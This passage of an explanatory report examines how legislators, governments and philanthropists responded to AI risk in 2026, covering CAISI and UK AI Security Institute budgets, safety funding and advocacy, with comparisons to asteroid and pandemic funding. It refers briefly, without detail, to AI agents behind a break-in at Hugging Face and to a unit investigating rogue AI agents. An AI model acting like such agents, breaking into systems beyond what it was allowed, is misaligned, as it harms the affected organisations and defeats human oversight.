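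As of 4 December, legislators still had no clear agreement on what to include in a final safety bill, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). They had not settled whether to override state laws or whether to create a new Senate committee. Nat Purser, whose institute wants mandatory audits of frontier developers, was still more hopeful than a year earlier because the public was more engaged and states were passing their own laws.

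### Why nobody can say what caused what

Warner and Obernolte had been working on their proposals before anyone in Congress knew about the agents, so the break-in did not prompt all of this activity. The dates suggest that it affected the timing of some bills, since Lieu and Moran introduced theirs two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The House members' letter and the new caucus both cited the break-in as a reason to act, but legislators tend to cite whatever recent event best supports what they already want.

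Coxon resigned seven weeks after the disclosure, and Amodei's essay and Hinton's briefing followed within days. The election was less than two months away, and many candidates were already campaigning on data centres and jobs. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) notes that many factors appear to have driven the result. A Democrat who demanded a vote on AI in September may have feared a catastrophe, wanted to embarrass Johnson before the election, or both.

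Counting bills wouldn't separate these causes. Suppose members had introduced four AI safety bills in May, six in June, nine in July and thirteen in August. The number would already have been growing by about half each month before the break-in, so August's total wouldn't show that the break-in had any effect.

Legislators in Britain and Canada offer a better comparison, because they heard about the same break-in and the same warnings but had no American midterm to fight. Researchers could compare what they said and proposed before 21 July, between then and Coxon's resignation on 8 September, and afterwards. The break-in would be the likelier cause if Canadian MPs became much more active in August, and the warnings would be if they did so only in mid-September. Parliaments often take a summer break, so researchers would have to count letters and public statements as well as debates.

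## Turning concern into budgets and grants

By early December 2026 Congress had appropriated no money in response to the break-in at Hugging Face, but on 24 October the British government had announced an extra £120 million for its AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before release, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The United States has an institute with much the same job, but its yearly appropriation has stayed at $10 million for three years. Politicians in both countries were worried about AI, but British ministers could decide to spend the money themselves.

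### What a funder needs to know

A British minister who wants money has to persuade the Treasury. The Treasury sets each department's budget in a spending review every few years and can add to it in the annual Budget. Departments support large requests with a business case that explains why the country needs the project, whether the benefits exceed the cost and who will run it. Parliament votes on these spending plans but rarely changes them.

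In Washington the president sends Congress a budget request, which Congress can ignore. The appropriations committees divide a total among twelve subcommittees, and the one that funds the American AI institute also funds NASA, the Department of Justice and the weather satellites. Its Senate bill for fiscal 2027 came to about $81 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The committee gave substantial extra money to the 2030 census because the Constitution requires a census. The committee also requires agencies to report any programme that runs more than 10 percent over budget. Advocates for AI testing are therefore competing with programmes that are required by law and have a known cost.

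A foundation can move much faster. A programme officer reads the proposal, asks people who know the applicant and recommends a grant, sometimes within weeks. The officer doesn't have to treat applicants equally or explain a refusal.

Governments and foundations want similar information. The table compares a bare warning with the testing laboratory from the invented example of the senator.

| What the funder needs | "AI could kill everyone" | The testing laboratory |
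|---|---|---|
| A defined task | None | Test frontier models for dangerous biological knowledge |
| A responsible body | None | A government laboratory |
| A cost | Unknown | $15 million a year |
| A way to tell whether it worked | Survival, which proves little | Serious faults that the developer had missed and then fixed |

The last row is the hardest to fill in because officials can't count the catastrophes that a laboratory prevented. The applicant has to offer something else to count, such as private investment. For one British research programme, the government aims to attract £1.5 billion of private investment with £500 million of public money, according to a letter on the UK Parliament website. Officials can check later how much was invested.

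### How Britain came to fund a taskforce

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. It was also planning a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind tools like ChatGPT, and on 24 April it gave the taskforce an initial £100 million. Ministers talked mostly about business and wanted Britain to build and use such models safely. They modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, a small team, led by an outside investor, that had bought COVID-19 vaccines quickly.

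The taskforce was therefore funded before safety became its main job. Over the next two months, several people gave Prime Minister Rishi Sunak reasons to change its purpose. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, had warned in the Financial Times that April of a race to "God-like AI" and argued for slowing it down. On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the government's account of the meeting listed existential threats among the risks they discussed. All three executives signed the extinction statement released six days later. In June Sunak announced a summit on AI safety, the three companies promised the government early access to their models, and Hogarth became the taskforce's chair.

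These dates show who reached Sunak but not whose argument influenced him most. He also had a political reason to listen, because a summit let him present Britain as a leader in technology.

Sunak gave the people who warned him much less than they had asked for. Hogarth wanted to slow the race and the signatories of the pause letter wanted a moratorium, but Sunak funded researchers, computing power and tests. This needed no new law, so opponents had no bill to fight, and the companies had already agreed to cooperate. It cost less than 0.01 percent of a year's public spending, and Sunak, unlike the invented senator, could move the money himself.

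Hogarth reported that when he arrived, the department had one full-time researcher working on frontier AI. The taskforce recruited more from companies and universities, and at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 it became the AI Safety Institute. The government promised to fund the institute at the taskforce's 2024–25 level each year until the end of the decade, as long as it could show it still needed the money.

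The institute survived a change of government in 2024. In its June 2025 spending review, the new Labour government gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. This was part of £2 billion for AI from 2026–27 to 2029–30 (dates from Highways Magazine), so the institute's share averages about £60 million a year. The extra £120 million raises its total to £360 million.

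The AI Security Institute gives some of its money to outside researchers. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million fund offering up to £200,000 per project, and the institute puts its grant funding at more than £15 million. Researchers who get these grants depend less on donors with shares in AI companies.

### From "safety" to "security"

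In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. He told Parliament that the new name better reflected the risks the team had always prioritised, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He added that the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias.

People who worried about discrimination by AI systems had reason to be disappointed, although Kyle said that other parts of his department dealt with it. Those who worried about extinction had less reason, because the institute kept its researchers and tests when it dropped "safety" from its name. The change came days after Vice-President Vance attacked excessive regulation in a speech in Paris, so it may also have been meant to appeal to the US government.

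Ministers justified the new funding in October 2026 in similar terms. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) argued that Britain would gain economically from AI only if businesses and public services could withstand "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". Even the technology trade association techUK had asked for more funding for the institute before the Budget, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) called the result "a welcome win". The institute poses little threat to techUK's members because it tests models but can't ban them, and its approval may help members sell their products.

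The Budget also included £165 million for biosecurity and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit is close to what people who warn about loss of control have wanted, although ministers presented it as a national security measure. On 22 October, two days before the announcement, governments and companies had taken websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The PHP scare probably made the package easier to announce rather than causing it, since a package this large usually takes months to prepare.

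### The American institute

The US government set up its own AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Officials said the new name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Both countries dropped "safety" within months of each other, but only the British institute's budget then grew, so the new name can't be what persuaded the Treasury.

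CAISI got $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. Since May 2025, that fund has given priority to projects that repay in full, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026). If CAISI had to repay the whole loan over five years from a $10 million annual budget, repayments would take a fifth of that budget each year.

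The British institute has almost six times as much money as CAISI and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer. Neither can stop a company from releasing a model. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for recent models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that wants more work on AI safety, but anyone can check the companies' documents.

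CAISI also has less influence within its own government, a problem that a bigger budget would not solve. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked at Anthropic. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models, CAISI seems to have tested one of them, but its results apparently had little effect on the decision.

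Members of Congress from both parties say they want to help CAISI. Jay Obernolte's bill would write it into law and authorise $20 million a year. He thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million. His June draft with Lori Trahan would have authorised that amount for each year from 2027 to 2029 (FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it because nobody could yet know what CAISI would need. Transformer instead attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that kept the bill within a $20 million ceiling set by the appropriators. A bipartisan group of four senators has a separate bill to make CAISI permanent, and a version of it passed committee in 2024 (MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*).

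None of these bills would itself fund CAISI, because appropriators still have to provide the money that other committees authorise, and they have been busy with larger disputes. President Trump asked for $854 million for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, which currently gets $1.85 billion. A House subcommittee offered $1.3 billion (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *House panel reins in Trump's proposed cuts to science funding*). Part of that reduction comes from smaller earmarks, the projects that members of Congress choose for their districts. Excluding earmarks, the House proposal would cut the agency's funding from $1.19 billion to $1.03 billion, or about 14 percent.

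Congress had not passed any regular spending bill when the fiscal year began on 1 October. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) reports that a stopgap law provides funding until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels. At a hearing the day after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that CAISI could use more resources. Four months later, CAISI was still funded at last year's amount, although a Republican sponsor, the committee's senior Democrat and the White House science office had all supported an increase.

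### Who pays for AI safety

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest established funder of AI safety. Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who provide most of its money, have given away more than $4 billion in all, the largest share to global health, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the foundation committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and supporting people to work on the problem). In 2025 the figure was $351 million, according to Manifund (2026), a platform for funding charitable projects. By Manifund's count, the average grant from the foundation's main AI fund has also grown, from about $1.7 million in 2025 to $3.2 million so far in 2026. That count excludes some of the largest grants, such as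 more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which helped investigate the break-in.

Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn is another major donor. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) reports that he, like Moskovitz, funds research into whether advanced AI could threaten humanity. Much of his money goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports political advocacy.

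The AI companies could soon overtake them all. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI, promised at least $1 billion in grants for 2026, compared with $7.6 million in 2024 (Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026)). But the $1 billion also covers medical research, jobs and community programmes. The foundation has pledged $25 billion over the longer term but hasn't said when it will spend the money, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

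*Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund. Those shares would be worth $75 billion at the company's IPO valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's seven co-founders also say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. If the fund spent 5 percent of its value each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $375 million a year, slightly more than Coefficient Giving committed in 2025.

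Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of safety money depends on AI companies' share sales. Much of that money will probably stay in shares for years. If a strict law reduced Anthropic's value by a third, it would also reduce the money available by $25 billion, so the people managing it would have an awkward reason to prefer research grants to a campaign for that law.

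### How the Center for AI Policy ran out of money

Donors spend far more on research than on politics. Tristan Williams, who worked at the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), estimated that less than 3 percent of AI safety funding goes to direct advocacy, meaning contact with policymakers (Williams (2025), *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*). His best guess was about $20 million out of $800 million a year, with a range of 1 to 15 percent. He called this very rough because donors don't publish every grant. He also thought the field employed three to five governance researchers for every advocate.

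CAIP, which Larsen ran in 2023, openly asked Congress for strong laws against catastrophic risks. It wrote a model bill that combined mandatory private audits with a small government office that could block an AI model's release. In under two years, it held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Three offices accepted its changes to their draft bills, but none of those bills passed.

In May 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), announced that it had about $150,000 left and needed at least $1.6 million a year. A year earlier, several donors had written six-figure cheques after half-hour calls. By the time of the announcement, Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and others had all turned it down. Green-Lowe said none of them could give him a specific criticism of its work. Some thought other projects were more promising, and some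 no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer. CAIP closed soon afterwards.

CAIP's own problems are part of the explanation. Williams says it hired too quickly, put people in the wrong jobs and lacked technical expertise, and that two founding members left early amid disagreements over direction. People who knew the donors told him that these problems mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy, and he partly changed his mind. Two former employees are not neutral sources on why their employer closed, but Williams deserves some credit for reporting evidence against his own side.

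Research groups had an easier time raising money in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports more than $30 million in commitments that year for FAR.AI, which does technical research and trains researchers. That is almost 19 times what CAIP needed for a year. But FAR.AI may have been the better organisation, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from funders preferring research.

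Some commenters suspected that donors with stakes in AI companies avoid groups that want to slow those companies down. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake, which Forbes India valued at about $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Tallinn does not fit this theory well, because he was also an early investor in Anthropic, yet the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported CAIP several times.

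American tax law also discourages funding for advocacy. Donors can't deduct gifts to groups whose main work is lobbying, and many foundations can't give to them at all. So a foundation officer who is convinced that Congress must act may still fund a research paper instead of lobbying.

### Should donors pay for more advocacy?

Green-Lowe argued that Congress was ready to listen in spring 2023, but that the AI safety movement wasted the opportunity because it had neither a concrete policy nor a political network. He wanted CAIP to have both ready for the next crisis. The break-in at Hugging Face came about 14 months after his appeal. Donors had stopped paying for CAIP's preparations shortly before Congress needed them, though its absence may have made little difference because other groups were lobbying Congress by then.

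Advocacy can look like a bargain. Suppose Congress would otherwise give CAISI $20 million a year, and a group wants to raise this to $100 million for three years, an increase of $240 million in total. If the group spends $1.6 million and raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points, it adds $12 million to CAISI's funding on average. It would break even if it raised the chance by about 0.7 points.

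Donors can reasonably reply that nobody can measure an effect of 0.7 points. Zelizer had to randomise briefings on 16 bills to detect a difference of about five points in cosponsorship, and a campaign for one budget line gives a donor a single result. Advocacy can also do harm, whereas a wasted research grant usually loses only the money granted. If the group is as likely to lose the $240 million by offending a committee chair as to win it by persuading one, the expected gain is zero.

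Williams acknowledges that advocates can make an issue partisan or help pass a bad law that Congress then leaves in place for decades. He argues that AI was going to become a political issue anyway, so donors should compare careful advocates with the lobbyists who will be there even if the advocates are not. He worries less about advocates competing for officials' time. Bill Foster came to CAIP's demonstration day and later attended other AI safety events, and Williams thinks this suggests that meetings can create interest as well as use it up.

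The case for funding more advocates is fairly strong if Williams's 3 percent is even roughly right, because research that no official hears about can't change a law. But that case applies to experienced advocates with a specific request, and it doesn't mean donors were wrong to refuse CAIP. Donors could also make a randomised trial a condition of paying for briefings.

The balance has shifted since 2025. Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms, over three times Williams's estimate for a year of direct advocacy. But advertisements for candidates can't replace people who can explain to staffers what an audit should cover.

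### Asteroids: a list that scientists can finish

Astronomers have turned a warning about extinction into a lasting public programme. In March 1989 a large asteroid missed Earth by about 700,000 kilometres, and nobody noticed it until it had passed. Congress asked NASA to study the danger. A group of astronomers responded with *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992), which proposed a network of telescopes that would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run.

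NASA never built that network. But in 1998 it promised Congress that within ten years it would find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, which are big enough to cause a global disaster. It reached the target slightly late, using existing telescopes and roughly $4 million a year.

The target was easy to check, even though nobody knew exactly how many asteroids there were. If astronomers scan a patch of sky and 90 of the 100 large asteroids they see are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is about 90 percent complete. Legislators could track this percentage each year, and each asteroid with a known, safe orbit was one less to worry about.

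After that success, Congress gave NASA a harder task in 2005, to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but for years it provided little extra money. NASA's inspector general reported in 2014 that the programme had found only about 10 percent of them, although its budget had grown from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million. By 2019 NASA was spending about $150 million a year on planetary defence, including a spacecraft that changed an asteroid's orbit in 2022. It still missed the 2020 deadline by a wide margin. The law's clear target did not secure the money by itself, but it let astronomers point out every year how far NASA was falling short.

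### Pandemics: money after each outbreak

Pandemic preparedness gets far more money than asteroid detection, but its funding is much less steady. After the 2001 attacks, including the anthrax letters, Congress greatly increased grants to help state and local health departments prepare for emergencies. The nonprofit Trust for America's Health has tracked these budgets since then.

| Federal preparedness grants | Early 2000s | 2020 | Change before inflation |
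|---|---|---|---|
| State and local health departments | About $940 million | $675 million | −28% |
| Hospitals | $515 million | About $276 million | −46% |

After inflation, the grants to health departments had fallen by about half when COVID-19 arrived.

Congress paid for each outbreak separately. It approved about $7.7 billion for swine flu in 2009 and $5.4 billion for Ebola in 2014. President Obama asked for $1.9 billion for Zika in February 2016. Congress approved $1.1 billion in late September, after most of the mosquito season. Emergency funds can buy vaccines, but a health department can't hire permanent staff with money that runs out in two years.

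Even COVID-19 did not end this pattern. In September 2021, after the pandemic had killed more than 600,000 Americans, the Biden administration proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for the next one. Congress never funded the full plan. One likely reason is that voters do little to reward prevention. Another is that preparedness has no defined endpoint, so an official looking for savings can always cut it a little without missing a target.

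### Which of the two AI resembles

Testing frontier models, like searching for asteroids, takes only a few specialists in one agency, costs little by government standards, and can find a danger before anyone gets hurt. The British institute won its first £100 million and the £240 million of 2025 before any incident like the one at Hugging Face, much as the astronomers got their survey without an impact.

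But an asteroid's orbit stays much the same for decades, while a new AI model can make last year's test results useless. AI also makes money for companies, unlike asteroids. In these respects AI is more like disease: new threats keep appearing, so the work never ends, and many agencies have to take part. AI also now produces the kind of frightening event that brings in emergency money, and most of Britain's October package followed a summer of such events.

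AI researchers could borrow the astronomers' way of measuring progress. Suppose two teams test the same model separately. One finds 40 serious faults, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. If the teams were equally likely to find every fault, the total would be about

40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100.

Together the two teams have found 58 faults, so about 42 remain. The true total is probably higher, because some faults are much easier to find than others and both teams will find the easy ones. The count also has to start again with each new model. Still, a budget official could ask every year how many serious faults the institute thinks it is missing, and whether another £10 million would reduce the number.

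The British government may keep funding the institute without such a figure while AI incidents are in the news, but the institute will need one in a year without incidents when the Treasury is looking for savings.
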